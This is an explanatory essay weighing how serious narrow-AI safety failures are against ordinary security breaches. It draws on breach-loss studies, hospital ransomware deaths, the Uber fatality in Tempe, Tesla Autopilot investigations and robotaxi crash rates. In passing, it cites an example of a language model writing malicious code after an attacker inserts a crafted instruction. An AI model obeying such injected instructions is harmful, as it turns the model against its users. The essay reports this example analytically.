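# Are safety failures of narrow AI as serious as ordinary cybersecurity failures?

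## What is being compared, and where does the claim come from?

Narrow AI is software that does one kind of job, such as driving a car or scoring card payments for fraud, and must be redesigned to do another. A safety failure occurs when such a system causes harm without an attacker's involvement, as when a driverless car hits a pedestrian or a fraud model freezes an honest customer's account. In a security breach, which can affect any computer system, an intruder steals data, alters it or shuts the system down. Companies, insurers and regulators have to decide how seriously to take each, and whether the habits they formed over decades of breaches will also work for the newer problem of safety failures.

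One answer is that the two are about equally serious. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) puts the failures of narrow AI at "the same, moderate, level of criticality" as those of cybersecurity. It treats failures of general AI, meaning a system that could switch between domains as a person does, as more serious. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who founded the Cyber Security Lab at the University of Louisville, is the paper's only human author. His listed co-author, M. S. Spellchecker, is Microsoft software. *When Should Co-Authorship Be Given to AI?* (Transformer, Note and colleagues), a spoof that Yampolskiy helped to write, cites the paper as an example of a machine listed as an author.

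### The argument of 2016 and its evidence

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker start from a rule they call the Fundamental Theorem of Security: every security system eventually fails. They therefore focus on the consequences of failure. In ordinary cybersecurity they find these "unpleasant but tolerable in most cases", since someone loses money, privacy or perhaps their life. They give failures of narrow AI the same importance. They treat general AI differently because one failure of a superintelligent system could destroy everything. After a cybersecurity breach, defenders get another chance, and the breach may have been partial, with only a small amount of data lost. Control over a superintelligence can't be partial in this way. So the safety of general AI would have to aim for no successful attacks at all, rather than fewer of them as in cybersecurity.

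The claim about narrow AI takes up half a sentence of this argument, and Yampolskiy gives no reason for it. It serves as a contrast to the part he cares about. The paper also uses "importance" in the body but "criticality" in the abstract, and defines neither term.

The paper lists sixteen dated AI failures, from a 1959 problem-solving program that could not solve real-world problems to a 2016 chatbot that turned abusive on Twitter. Yampolskiy chose the entries by hand, some of them from suggestions by his Facebook and Twitter contacts, and kept only the first case of each kind of failure. He left out bugs unrelated to the system's intelligence and anything caused by hacking or another deliberate act.

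The entries vary widely in severity. In one, a robot in a car plant grabbed a man and killed him. In another, a voice assistant told to call its user an ambulance began to address the user as "Ambulance". The list also includes a Go program's loss of a game, the 2010 Flash Crash on the stock market, and the 1983 false alarm of a Soviet missile-warning system. Apart from the words "trillion dollar" beside the Flash Crash, the list has no measure of harm, and there is no matching list of security breaches to compare it with.

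Yampolskiy and Spellchecker also see an exponential trend in the timeline, but it adds little support for the claim. Ten of the sixteen entries date from 2015 and 2016, just when Yampolskiy was collecting them. A count of first occurrences gathered this way probably reflects press attention as much as the number of failures, and a rise in frequency would not show how serious each failure is. The claim is best read as an informed guess by someone who knew security well, though it may still be right.

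The claim has been repeated without new evidence. Yampolskiy's journal article *Predicting future AI failures from historic examples* (2018) repeats the sentence about moderate criticality almost word for word and presents the collection as a first attempt at a public data set of AI failures. His version for general readers, *AI Will Fail, Like Everything Else, Eventually* (Mind Matters, 2020), has a longer list of twenty entries, none later than 2016, and no longer includes the comparison with cybersecurity.

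Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) quote the claim at the start of *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* to support the view that present-day AI can do only as much harm as the power people give it allows. They then develop a method for rating an AI system's risks before it fails. The method is more careful than the premise, because an analyst separately records how long the AI's output takes to have an effect, how well operators can see what is happening, how often they check and, on a scale from 0 to 5, how easily they can correct a fault.

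The analyst records maximum damage as a separate entry and estimates it by imagining a human adversary who has seized the component and wants to do as much harm as possible. Williams and Yampolskiy add that an accident will almost always do much less. If so, a breach sets the upper limit on damage, and a safety failure in the *same* system falls somewhere below it. This doesn't settle how a typical car crash compares with a typical data theft, because they happen to different systems.

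### Terms

Testing the claim means supplying the definitions it lacks.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow AI | A system built for one domain that cannot move to another without redesign | A fraud-scoring model, which cannot steer a car |
| AI safety failure | Harm, or a near miss, that results from what an AI system does or fails to do, with no attacker needed | A driverless car does not brake for a cyclist |
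| Security breach | An event in which someone without authority compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its data | A thief copies a hospital's patient files |
| Incident | An event that has caused harm or come close to it | A car runs a red light and just misses a pedestrian |
| Flaw | A weakness that could lead to an incident; in security, a vulnerability | Camera software cannot recognise an overturned lorry |
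| Severity | How bad the harm of one incident is | One broken leg, or one emptied bank account |
| Exposure | How many people, miles, decisions or machines are subject to a failure | All the applicants whom a hiring filter screens in a year |
| Criticality | Severity taken together with exposure and with how far people can stop or undo the harm | A small scoring error that touches every applicant and that nobody can appeal |

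Security engineers try to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read the data. Integrity means that data and programs stay unchanged unless someone with permission changes them, so an intruder who alters a dose in a prescription database violates it. Availability means that the system works when its users need it. Ransomware attacks availability by locking files until the owner pays.

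All of these are properties of a system rather than injuries to a person, so the two definitions are less parallel than they look. A breach occurs as soon as an intruder reads the files, even if nobody is ever harmed, whereas a safety failure requires harm or a near miss. A safety failure can also leave all the security properties intact. When the fraud model froze the honest customer's account, its data stayed secret, its code was unaltered and its servers kept running. Comparing the number of breaches with the number of safety failures therefore means comparing slightly different kinds of thing, and the security count will tend to include more cases in which little happened.

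Most of these writers separate the two fields by intent. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) assign unintended harm to safety and deliberate attack to security. They point out that a car may be safe in normal traffic but open to remote hacking, and that a medical system may protect its records well but still give biased results. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, from CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, makes the same distinction, placing attacks on AI systems among the intentional harms and AI failures among the unintentional ones. In *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, Scott and Yampolskiy (2019) instead describe AI safety as an extreme subset of cybersecurity. Intent is the more useful distinction here, because their definition would mean comparing a part with its whole.

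Some incidents are both safety failures and security breaches. When an intruder hijacks a car and it crashes, Lin and colleagues treat the crash as a safety failure caused by a security breach. Because the crash required an attacker, a comparison of harms should count it as a breach. Williams and Yampolskiy found few such mixed cases among the 92 incidents then in a public database of AI failures. Eight involved some degree of malicious intent, and two of those were hacking. But the database was built to collect AI failures, so it is a poor source for finding security breaches.

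The comparison also needs to separate incidents from flaws, because setting a list of vulnerabilities beside a list of car crashes compares possible harms with actual ones. In 2024 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, published *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, which proposes calling actual harms "AI incidents" and potential dangers "AI hazards". A near miss would seem to be a hazard under these definitions. The definition of an incident, as reproduced by the research blog beSpacific, covers injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. It doesn't list loss of privacy separately, so that would have to count as a violation of rights.

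Two made-up cases show how the last three terms in the table are related. Suppose a scoring error costs each of a million applicants twenty dollars. The severity is trivial, but the exposure is large and the total loss is twenty million dollars. If the firm can refund everyone within a week, the criticality is lower than the total suggests. Now suppose a car crash kills one passenger. The severity is about as high as it can be for one person, but there is hardly any exposure if the fault is in a single damaged sensor. If the same fault is in software that every car of that model runs, the severity of the crash is unchanged but the criticality is far higher.

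### Borderline cases

Some systems fit the definition of narrow AI badly, and rule-based software is the oldest example. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker grant that, on the most extreme reading, any program with a single "if statement" counts as narrow AI and every bug in it as an AI failure. Scott and Yampolskiy use a definition almost as broad, arguing that people stop calling a technique AI once it works. Their cases include a design fault in Intel chips and a digital exchange that lost $137 million because the only holder of its master password died, but neither is an AI failure in any useful sense.

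The 2016 paper already contains a better test, which defines an AI failure as a mistake made by the intelligence the system was designed to exhibit. This excludes a payroll program crashing but includes hand-written rules wrongly flagging benefit claims as fraudulent, because those rules sort people's cases just as a trained model would.

When a car with driver assistance crashes, it is hard to say who failed. The system steers and brakes, but a person remains responsible for watching the road, whereas a driverless car has nobody in that role. The fatal "self driving car" accident on the 2016 list was the death of a Tesla driver using Autopilot, a driver assistance system. Scott and Yampolskiy group a Tesla crash with the death of a pedestrian whom an Uber car had misclassified, and call both cars semi-autonomous. In such crashes, the software fails to detect the danger and then the human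 misses it too; CSET has a separate category for failures of human oversight. These crashes are safety failures because they needed no attacker, but figures for them cannot be used as figures for driverless cars.

General-purpose models are the hardest case, and they hardly existed in 2016. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker call a system domain-specific if it cannot switch domains without significant redesign. The chess computer Deep Blue, for example, cannot sort mail. A large language model does not fit this definition. In the examples of Lin and colleagues, such a model gives wrong medical advice and, without being redesigned, writes malicious code after an attacker inserts a crafted instruction.

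These models don't fit the second half of the 2016 claim either, because the argument there goes directly from general AI to superintelligence. They fall between the two halves, so evidence about them counts neither for nor against the claim about narrow AI. A chatbot that handles only insurance claims but runs on a general model is a borderline case. Its maker built it for one domain, but the underlying model would do other work if someone changed its instructions. Yampolskiy anticipated some of this difficulty and called separating narrow projects from potentially general ones an open problem.

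### Four things "comparable" could mean

Even with the terms defined, the claim could be true on one reading and false on another. It might mean that typical failures of the two kinds do about as much harm, that their worst cases are about as bad, that people can recover from them about equally well, or that the same methods work for handling both.

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker seem to mean typical harm when they write "in most cases". Testing their claim requires records of ordinary incidents, the harm each one caused, and a measure of use, so that incidents can be expressed as rates such as crashes per million miles, wrongful rejections per thousand decisions, or breaches per company per year. Without such rates, the more widely used technology will tend to look more dangerous. The harms are also hard to measure in a single unit, because a stolen database means lost money and privacy, a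 crash can kill someone, and a biased classifier can deny someone a job or a loan. Scott and Yampolskiy sort consequences into physical, mental, emotional, financial, social and cultural ones, but don't say how to weigh them against each other. Unless someone does, each kind of harm needs its own comparison.

Averages are nearly useless for judging the worst cases. A field whose incidents are mostly trivial can still produce a catastrophe once in thirty years, and a short record may not contain it yet. The evidence has to come from the few largest events and from an engineering argument about how far one fault could spread. Such arguments depend heavily on how many further failures the analyst considers. Williams and Yampolskiy give the example of a component that controls cooling at a nuclear plant. If it malfunctions and the backup works, the plant loses a day's production. If the backup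 also fails, the plant may lose its core, and if the containment then fails, a meltdown could harm millions of people. The 2016 paper makes no explicit claim about the worst that narrow AI could do.

The original argument depends mainly on recovery, since it distinguishes general AI by the lack of a second chance. But a developer may get a second chance when a victim does not. A car company can correct its software after a fatal crash, but that doesn't help the passenger who died. A bank can refund stolen money, but nobody can make a leaked medical record secret again. Evidence on recovery would cover how long people took to stop the harm, how much the victims got back, and whether the repair reached every copy of the system. Williams and Yampolskiy propose ratings for time delay and correctability, which are the right sort of measure, although they estimate in advance what an incident record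 would show afterwards.

Whether the two fields can share methods has little to do with how much harm a failure causes. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Random noise may garble it, so she attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the message, and Bob recomputes it on arrival to check that the two match. If Eve alters the message on purpose, the checksum doesn't help, because she can compute a new one to match. Alice then needs a code that depends on a secret key. The corrupted message might do Bob the same harm in both cases, but the remedies are different.

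Comparing the amount of harm therefore would not show whether a team trained on break-ins could deal with a biased classifier. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker generally favour borrowing methods from cybersecurity, but they make exceptions for superintelligent software, which they would not let outside users test before release. For narrow AI, the evidence has to be about the methods: whether a severity scale from one field gives sensible ratings in the other, whether response routines work when there is no intruder to remove, and whether a reporting rule written for breaches would cover a series of wrongful rejections.

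## How much harm do ordinary security breaches cause?

A typical security breach costs the affected organisation between $80,000 and $600,000, and a very few cost billions. The range for the typical case is wide because researchers see only the breaches that someone had a reason to record. Insurers record claims, companies report losses to their shareholders, and courts publish settlements. None of them routinely records what happened to the customer whose data leaked or the patient whose operation the hospital postponed.

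### The typical loss

Many loss figures come from one database, formerly Advisen's and now run by Zywave, an insurance software company. Its incidents are drawn from breach disclosures, company filings, lawsuits and freedom-of-information requests. The *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), by the research firm Cyentia Institute, uses more than 150,000 of these incidents. The median known loss between 2015 and 2024 was $603,000 in 2024 dollars.

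Most incidents in the collection have no loss figure. The figures that exist usually cover direct costs, such as lost revenue, legal settlements and cleanup, and leave out damage to the company's reputation, so they are too low. But minor incidents are recorded less completely than major ones, so many cheap breaches are missing, which biases the median upward, and nobody knows which of the two errors is larger.

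The estimated loss from a typical incident can depend heavily on which records are used. Cyentia's analysts also examined attacks from 2024 that Feedly, a service that monitors news and other online sources, found in recent coverage. The median loss in that set was $28.5 million, because journalists write about the big attacks. In Cyentia's main data, the headline figure of "almost $3 million" for a typical incident comes from the 2024 end of a trend line, while the median of the actual 2024 losses was $950,000.

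Insurance claims give a lower figure. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* covers about 70,000 US claims for incidents between January 2019 and October 2025, of which about 38,000 led to a payment. The median loss was $83,000, including the deductible paid by the customer and the amount the insurer paid or set aside. The study left out claims where the loss was smaller than the deductible, so the median for all claims would be lower. It can also understate large losses, because policies have limits and large companies often buy layers of cover from several insurers, so that no single claim shows the whole loss. Verizon therefore treats its figures as minimums.

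Part of the gap between $83,000 and $603,000 probably comes from the size of the victims. Small businesses make insurance claims for incidents that never reach court or the news. In Verizon's data, the median loss was about $38,000 for companies with less than $25 million in revenue and about $283,000 for those with more than $250 million. NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025), which uses another set of claims, shows an even larger difference in how often losses are very large. Only 0.7% of claims from companies with revenue below $2 billion reached $5 million, compared with 24% of claims from larger companies.

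The International Monetary Fund's 2024 chapter on cyber risk, by Barbosa, Chen and colleagues, put the median direct loss at about $0.4 million. That is close to Cyentia's figure, but both used the Advisen collection, so it is hardly independent confirmation. The collection includes accidents such as misdirected data and system failures, which aren't breaches in the sense used here because they involve no intruder. The chapter separated these from attacks and found that losses from malicious incidents were more than five times as large as the others, with a median of around $0.5 million.

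| Source | Records | Median loss | Large losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon | US insurance claims, 2019–2025 | $83,000 | 1 in 10 above $920,000; 1 in 40 above $5 million |
| Barbosa and colleagues | Public records, 2012–2023 | $0.4 million | 1 in 4 above $2.8 million |
| Cyentia Institute | Public records, 2015–2024 | $603,000 | 1 in 20 above $32 million |
| Cyentia Institute | News and online coverage, 2024 | $28.5 million | 1 in 20 above $787 million |

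Estimates of how often a company has an incident vary just as much. Barbosa and colleagues found an average chance of 1.2% a year in a sample of 16,945 firms from 42 countries. Cyentia's estimate for 2024 is 9.3%, but it is high by design because its analysts left out organisations with no recorded incidents.

### Why the average breach is not the typical one

In Cyentia's data the mean loss was $14 million, more than twenty times the median. This happens when a distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that a few extreme events account for much of the total. A common way to describe such losses is the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows the familiar bell curve. It needs only two numbers: the median, and sigma, which is the standard deviation of the logarithm and measures how widely the losses spread. The rest follows from two formulas:

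- mean = median × e^(σ²/2)
- 95th percentile = median × e^(1.645σ)

Suppose the median loss is $0.5 million, which is about right for a recorded attack, and sigma is 2. The mean is then 0.5 × e², or about $3.7 million, and the 95th percentile is 0.5 × e^3.29, or about $13 million. Only about 16% of incidents cost as much as the mean, and 1% cost more than $52 million. The costliest 5% of incidents account for about 64% of the total loss, and the cheaper half account for about 2%.

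A sigma of 2 is realistic. Verizon's percentiles imply a value of about 2, and Cyentia's imply about 2.4 or 2.5, which would concentrate the losses even more. The real tail may be heavier than the log-normal curve allows. With Verizon's median and a sigma of 2, the mean would be about $0.6 million, but Verizon, which doesn't publish its exact average, describes it as a seven-figure sum. A few very large claims must be raising the average above what the curve predicts.

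Barbosa and colleagues estimated the largest single loss that a country would see in a year, with a distribution that engineers use for rare maximum values such as the worst flood in a year. By 2021 this loss was $141 million in a median year and $2.5 billion once every ten years. These figures are for the worst-hit firm in a whole country, so any particular company is far less likely to suffer such a loss. One of the paper's chart headings could be misread on this point, because it describes the second figure as the chance that "a firm" loses that much.

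The credit reporting agency Equifax paid more than $1 billion in penalties after a 2017 breach that affected about 150 million consumers, according to the IMF's *Rising Cyber Threats Pose Serious Concerns for Financial Stability* (2024). That comes to about seven dollars a person, which suggests that the breach affected a very large number of people but probably did little harm to most of them. Penalties are only a rough measure of harm, though, because they reflect what regulators and courts could demand more than how much anyone suffered.

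### Three extreme cases

The largest losses tend to spread beyond one organisation. Cyentia Institute's 2021 *Information Risk Insights Study, Tsunami Edition* covers the 50 largest multi-party incidents on record, which had a median cost of $90 million. Insiders or outside partners caused or contributed to 34 of them, and those 34 accounted for 99% of the recorded losses.

In June 2017, attackers hid destructive software, now known as NotPetya, in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It disabled computers at companies around the world, including the shipping line Maersk and the drug maker Merck. It looked like ransomware, but victims who paid could not get their files back. The US and British governments blamed the Russian military. A White House estimate put the combined worldwide damage at about $10 billion. Sabotage by a state is hardly an ordinary breach, though most of the companies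 that suffered losses were bystanders.

Change Healthcare handles payments between American hospitals, pharmacies and insurers. When criminals hit it with ransomware in February 2024, many providers could not submit claims or collect payment for weeks. Its owner, UnitedHealth Group, reported costs of about $3.1 billion for that year and later estimated that the attackers may have taken the data of about 190 million people. The $3.1 billion does not include what hospitals and pharmacies lost while they waited for payment.

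A cyberattack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover at the end of August 2025 stopped production for about five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that rates the impact of cyber events, estimated the cost to the British economy at £1.9 billion. More than 5,000 organisations shared that cost, including the carmaker's suppliers and dealers.

These three figures can't be ranked against each other, because one covers worldwide damage, one a single company's costs and one a national economy. In all three cases, though, most victims were harmed because attackers had first breached a supplier, payment processor or customer that the victims depended on. The same pattern appears on a smaller scale in Verizon's claims data, where software supply chain incidents made up only 2% of claims but had a median loss of about $253,000, three times the overall median. The top 2.5% exceeded $100 million.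 Some of these incidents were not breaches, because Verizon's category includes both malicious code and serious bugs, such as the faulty update that caused the 2024 CrowdStrike outage.

### Injury and death

Breaches can also kill people, and the best evidence comes from hospitals. When ransomware locks a hospital's records, staff go back to paper, may lose access to scans and often send ambulances elsewhere. *Hacked to Pieces?*, a University of Minnesota working paper by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, identified 74 ransomware attacks that affected 163 US hospitals between 2016 and 2021, and linked them to claims data from Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for people aged 65 and over. In the first week of an attack, the number of patients fell by 17 to 25%, depending on the department, then recovered within two to three weeks.

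When a hospital turns ambulances away during an attack, its mix of patients changes, which would distort a comparison of death rates before and during the attack. The researchers therefore focused on people who were already in hospital when staff discovered the attack. They compared them with patients who had arrived in the previous five weeks and whose stay had ended before the attack. This comparison is also biased, because patients in hospital on any given day tend to be sicker than those who have already left. To remove that bias, the researchers made the same comparison at hospitals elsewhere in the state that had escaped the attack, and subtracted the second difference from the first.

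Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026) published the finished study in the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy*. In the supplement, they report that an attack raised the share of these patients who died in hospital by 1.27 percentage points, from a base of 3.74%. That is an increase of about a third, or roughly one additional death for every 80 patients. The standard error is 0.44 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 2.1 points. When they used hospitals attacked later as the comparison group, the increase was 1.40 points on a base of 3.64%.

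The direction of the effect seems fairly certain, but its size is less so. Adjusting for patients' age and health hardly changes the main estimate, but leaving out the two largest attacks lowers it to 1.15 points, with a standard error of 0.60 and a confidence interval that just reaches zero. The working paper's first estimate was only 0.77 points, with a 7% probability of a result at least that large if there were no effect. The working paper also found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital. Some attacks may have brought forward deaths that would have happened within weeks anyway, or the 30-day measure may be too noisy to show the effect. Neprash and colleagues found no clear increase in deaths at neighbouring hospitals, which took in many of the diverted patients.

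The total number of deaths appears to be small. *Study ties hospital ransomware to 38% mortality increase*, an article by the email security company Paubox, reports that an earlier version of the research attributed 42 to 67 deaths to the attacks of 2016 to 2021. That is an average of less than one death for each of the 74 attacks. The estimate covers only patients in traditional Medicare, so it omits most younger people, and it doesn't count nonfatal harm.

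A statistical study of this kind can't show which patients died because of an attack, but an investigation in Britain has linked one patient's death to an attack. In June 2024 criminals attacked Synnovis, which runs blood tests for several London hospitals, and doctors had to wait for results or do without them. A year later King's College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust said that a patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption. Its investigation found several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result because of the attack. The trust did not say that the patient would have lived without the attack.

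### Have AI-assisted attacks changed the figures?

Attackers can also use AI, which might make breaches more frequent, more costly or both. The newest loss studies are too early to show whether this happened in 2025 and 2026. Cyentia's loss data end with 2024. Verizon's claims data run to October 2025, but 60% of that year's claims were still open, so its analysts left 2025 out of their yearly comparisons. Lawsuits after a breach can take years, so even the 2024 totals may change.

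Losses were already rising before 2025. The median claim in Verizon's data grew by 80% between 2019 and 2024, while US consumer prices rose by about 23%. In Cyentia's data, publicly reported incidents rose from about 450 a quarter in 2008 to about 3,000 in 2024, which Cyentia attributes partly to new disclosure laws and partly to ransomware. A further increase in 2025 would therefore not show that AI was responsible unless it was steeper than the existing trend or appeared mainly in the kinds of attack where AI helps most.

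In email payment fraud, a criminal poses as a supplier and persuades an employee to send money to the wrong account, so the fraud depends largely on a convincing message. The median loss Verizon reported for this kind of fraud stayed around $55,000 from 2019 to 2024, even though chatbots that write fluent business prose were widely available by 2023. This is weak evidence that chatbots had not greatly changed the size of the typical loss by 2024. The median doesn't measure the number of attempts, and AI systems have improved a great deal since. Individual losses can also be much larger. Barbosa and colleagues describe a case from January 2024 in which employees of a multinational company transferred about $26 million after scammers faked a group video call.

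### How well does "moderate" fit?

In Cyentia's data, the median loss from a security breach in 2024 was 0.65% of the victim's annual revenue, which most companies can absorb or insure against. It is harder to say how many companies face something worse. Cyentia found that the top 5% of losses exceeded the victim's annual revenue. In Verizon's data, the worst 2.5% of claims started at only a little over 7% of revenue, even for small businesses. Insurance limits lower Verizon's figure and selective reporting raises Cyentia's, but the gap is too wide to be confident about how often a breach ruins a company.

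Estimates of the total harm differ so much that it is hard to say whether it is moderate. Barbosa and colleagues count almost $28 billion in reported direct losses worldwide between 2020 and early 2024, or about $7 billion a year. They also cite estimates that put the full cost at 1 to 10% of world output, or at least a trillion dollars. This hundredfold gap mostly reflects how little has been measured, but some of it is real, since investors often react to more than the direct costs. In about 90% of the incidents for which both figures were available, the company's market value fell by more than its reported loss. But share prices move for many reasons, and on average the reaction to an attack was small and not statistically strong.

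Some single incidents have cost billions of dollars and interrupted medical care for thousands of people, so "moderate" does not describe the worst breaches. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker were right that the consequences of security failures are tolerable "in most cases". But if losses are distributed as in the worked example, the costliest 5% of incidents account for nearly two-thirds of the total financial loss, which a judgement about most cases leaves out.

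## How much harm do self-driving vehicle failures cause?

Most reported crashes of driverless cars damage property and hurt nobody, but failures of self-driving software have also killed people. The evidence is better in some ways than it is for breaches. Investigators can often reconstruct a crash to a fraction of a second, and US companies have to report many crashes to the road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The evidence is usually weakest on how many miles the cars have driven.

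The term "self-driving" covers products with very different safety records. Engineers grade automation from Level 0 to Level 5. Driver assistance systems, such as Tesla's Autopilot, are Level 2. From Level 3 up, the system watches the road itself, at least in some places. Waymo's robotaxis carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. People use Autopilot mostly on fast main roads, while robotaxis do most of their driving on city streets.

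### The death in Tempe

In the best-documented failure, a Volvo that Uber was testing as a self-driving car, with a human supervisor, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any pedestrian crossing. The National Transportation Safety Board, a US agency that investigates accidents without assigning legal blame, obtained the car's data. The timeline below comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Lidar is a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

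| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle, outside the car's path (radar) | None; speed about 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Unknown stationary object (lidar) | None |
| 4.2 | Stationary vehicle | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object | None |
| 2.6 | Stationary bicycle | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle travelling along the next lane | None |
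| 1.5 | Unknown stationary object, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle in the car's path | Emergency recognised; braking suppressed for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle in the car's path | Audible alert; plan to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | No change | Operator takes the wheel at 39 mph |

The sensors had detected her in plenty of time. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier recorded positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. It treated her as stationary or, when it classified her as a vehicle or bicycle in a lane, predicted that she would travel along that lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a marked crossing.

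The car did not brake hard because Uber had designed it not to in this situation. The engineers worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason, so they added a one-second delay. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if it could avoid the collision completely while decelerating at no more than 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g). Otherwise, it would not brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

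Police found that the car could have decelerated at an average of 0.92 g on that road. At that rate, it would have needed about 21 metres to stop, and it was about 22 metres from the point of impact when its software detected the emergency. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car might still have hit her, but it would have been moving far more slowly.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber thought the two radar systems might interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. When Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its own system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an obvious interest in the result.

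The operator was the last safeguard, but she was looking down towards her phone for about a third of the time the car was moving. She looked down six seconds before the impact and didn't look up until one second before it. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but also called such distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, people's tendency to stop monitoring a machine that usually works. Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times before.

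Less than five months before the crash, Uber cut the number of operators in each car from two to one (Fortune, 2019). Its testing unit had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan. The NTSB listed the unit's poor safety culture as a contributing factor, along with weak state oversight and Herzberg's crossing the road while impaired by drugs.

The misclassification was clearly a failure of narrow AI, since the software was designed to recognise other road users and predict their movements. It became fatal because Uber had also removed or weakened safeguards that might have compensated for it. One person died, but the risk extended beyond one car because Uber's other Volvos ran the same system. Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have recognised Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact.

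### Tesla's Autopilot

Inattention plays an even larger part in crashes involving driver assistance. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) covers 956 Tesla crashes from 2018 to August 2023 in which someone initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. Investigators set aside 489, mostly because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was off. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path. In another 145, the car lost traction, for example on a wet road, and in 111 the driver had apparently switched off the automatic steering by accident.

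Thirteen of the frontal collisions were fatal, killing 14 people. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that many of these collisions were avoidable. Investigators could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver in 109 of the frontal collisions, and in 59 of those it was at least five seconds. In 82% of the 135 incidents where investigators could identify the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before the impact or not at all.

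NHTSA blamed a mismatch between how much Autopilot would do and how weakly it checked that the driver was paying attention. Drivers had crashed while passing all of Tesla's attention checks. When a driver tried to correct the steering, Autopilot resisted and then switched its steering off. The rival systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed. NHTSA also thought the name "Autopilot" encouraged people to trust the system too much.

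The count of 14 deaths is probably too low. NHTSA could not determine what happened in 131 crashes, four of them fatal, and it left out 75 crashes, one fatal, that involved a test version of Tesla's more advanced Full Self-Driving software. The injury figures are also incomplete. NHTSA attributes 49 injuries to the 211 frontal collisions, but its table shows that all 49 come from the first 143, with no injury figures for the other 68. However, some of these drivers might have crashed even without Autopilot, and NHTSA did not try to subtract those cases.

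Nobody can calculate a reliable crash rate from these figures. Tesla receives automatic data mainly from crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that American police record. Even when one deploys, a broken antenna or a poor mobile signal can stop the report. The known Autopilot deaths are a tiny share of the more than 200,000 deaths on American roads during the period NHTSA studied, but Autopilot also drove a small share of the miles. Comparing the two shares would require the missing data.

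In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen Autopilot's warnings. NHTSA closed its Autopilot investigation the following April and on the same day opened another into whether the recall remedy worked. In October 2025 it began investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which still requires a driver to supervise it, after reports that cars had run red lights and driven into opposing lanes.

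Not every fault of this kind is dangerous in practice. NHTSA also investigated complaints that Teslas braked suddenly with nothing ahead of them, and closed the case because of "a low demonstrated hazard to drivers". It added that closing the case did not rule out a safety defect.

### Robotaxi crashes in 2024 and 2025

Reported crashes involving self-driving vehicles nearly doubled in a year, while the estimated crash rate fell. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, use this as an example of why a count alone is misleading. They took crashes from NHTSA's reports and estimated miles driven from figures published by Waymo and the industry's trade association. Their data cover all vehicles at automation Levels 3 to 5, including test vehicles and robotaxis in service.

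| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported incidents with injury or property damage | 537 | 1,021 | × 1.9 |
| Estimated miles | 57 million | 187 million | × 3.3 |
| Incidents per million miles | 9.4 | 5.4 | × 0.58 |

Crashes per mile fell to 0.58 of their earlier rate, but the cars drove 3.3 times as many miles, so the total number of crashes almost doubled (0.58 × 3.3 ≈ 1.9). Mengesha and colleagues classify this trend as "mitigating", and note that the label can apply even while the total harm is large and growing.

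The crash counts are fairly reliable, although several companies may report the same crash and first reports are often incomplete. The mileage for 2025 is much less certain. Waymo had driven about 170 million miles in total by December 2025. Mengesha and colleagues used this figure to estimate mileage for the whole industry, averaging one estimate based on Waymo's 49% share of miles up to May 2025 and another based on its 68% share of crash reports. The second estimate is doubtful because it assumes that Waymo's cars crash about as often per mile as other companies' cars.

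If Waymo's true share was 49%, the industry drove about 234 million miles in 2025 and had 4.4 incidents per million miles. If it was 68%, the industry drove about 137 million miles and had 7.5 incidents per million. Both rates are lower than the 9.4 of 2024, but the improvement could be anywhere from about a fifth to a half. Mengesha and colleagues give a 91% probability that the trend is "mitigating", based on their own rough guesses about the size of the errors.

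They also don't discuss a rule change that may have distorted the figures. In June 2025 NHTSA stopped requiring reports of crashes with only slight damage, which would lower the reported crash rate for the second half of the year even if the cars drove no better.

### Recalls and investigations in 2026

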